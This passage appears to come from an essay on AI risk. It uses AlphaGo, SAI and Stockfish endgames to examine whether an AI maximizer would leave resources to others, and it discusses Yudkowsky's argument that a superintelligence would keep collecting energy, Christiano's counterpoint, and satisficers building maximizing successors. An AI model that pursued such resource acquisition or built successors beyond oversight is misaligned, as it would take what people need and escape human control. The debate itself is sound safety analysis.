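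A maximizer of success also stops being indifferent to extra points when its lead is in danger. In the endgames that Redmond reviewed, AlphaGo gave away points but kept the last half point. An opponent couldn't rely on those concessions, because AlphaGo would stop making them as soon as it needed the points to win. Indifference to a larger lead fits Thorstad's distinction between seeking power and seeking a catastrophic amount of it, but it doesn't guarantee anyone else a share.

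A small additional preference is enough to break a tie. SAI, for example, won by larger margins when it had a mild preference for points. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about AI in general. He thinks that if training gives an AI a hundred goals, at least one will probably always benefit from a little more energy. That goal would be enough to make the AI keep collecting energy, even if the other ninety-nine were fully satisfied.

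A small preference could also lead a system to leave resources alone. Davis objected that Yudkowsky's post didn't address the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligent systems might care slightly about what happens to people. If a system would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight, a slight concern might be enough to make it do so, provided no stronger preference outweighed it. Yudkowsky's reply to the people he was criticizing is that the size of the solar system doesn't make a system care about people. Game engines can't settle this disagreement, because their designers decide whether to reward anything besides winning.

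Yudkowsky argues that an agent that aims only for a good enough result might still build a successor that maximizes, since a maximizer would also deliver a good enough result. TsviBT likewise thinks that the generous version of Stockfish would stay generous only because Stockfish has no effective way to improve itself. AlphaGo couldn't build a successor either, so its games don't show whether slack would persist in an agent that could.
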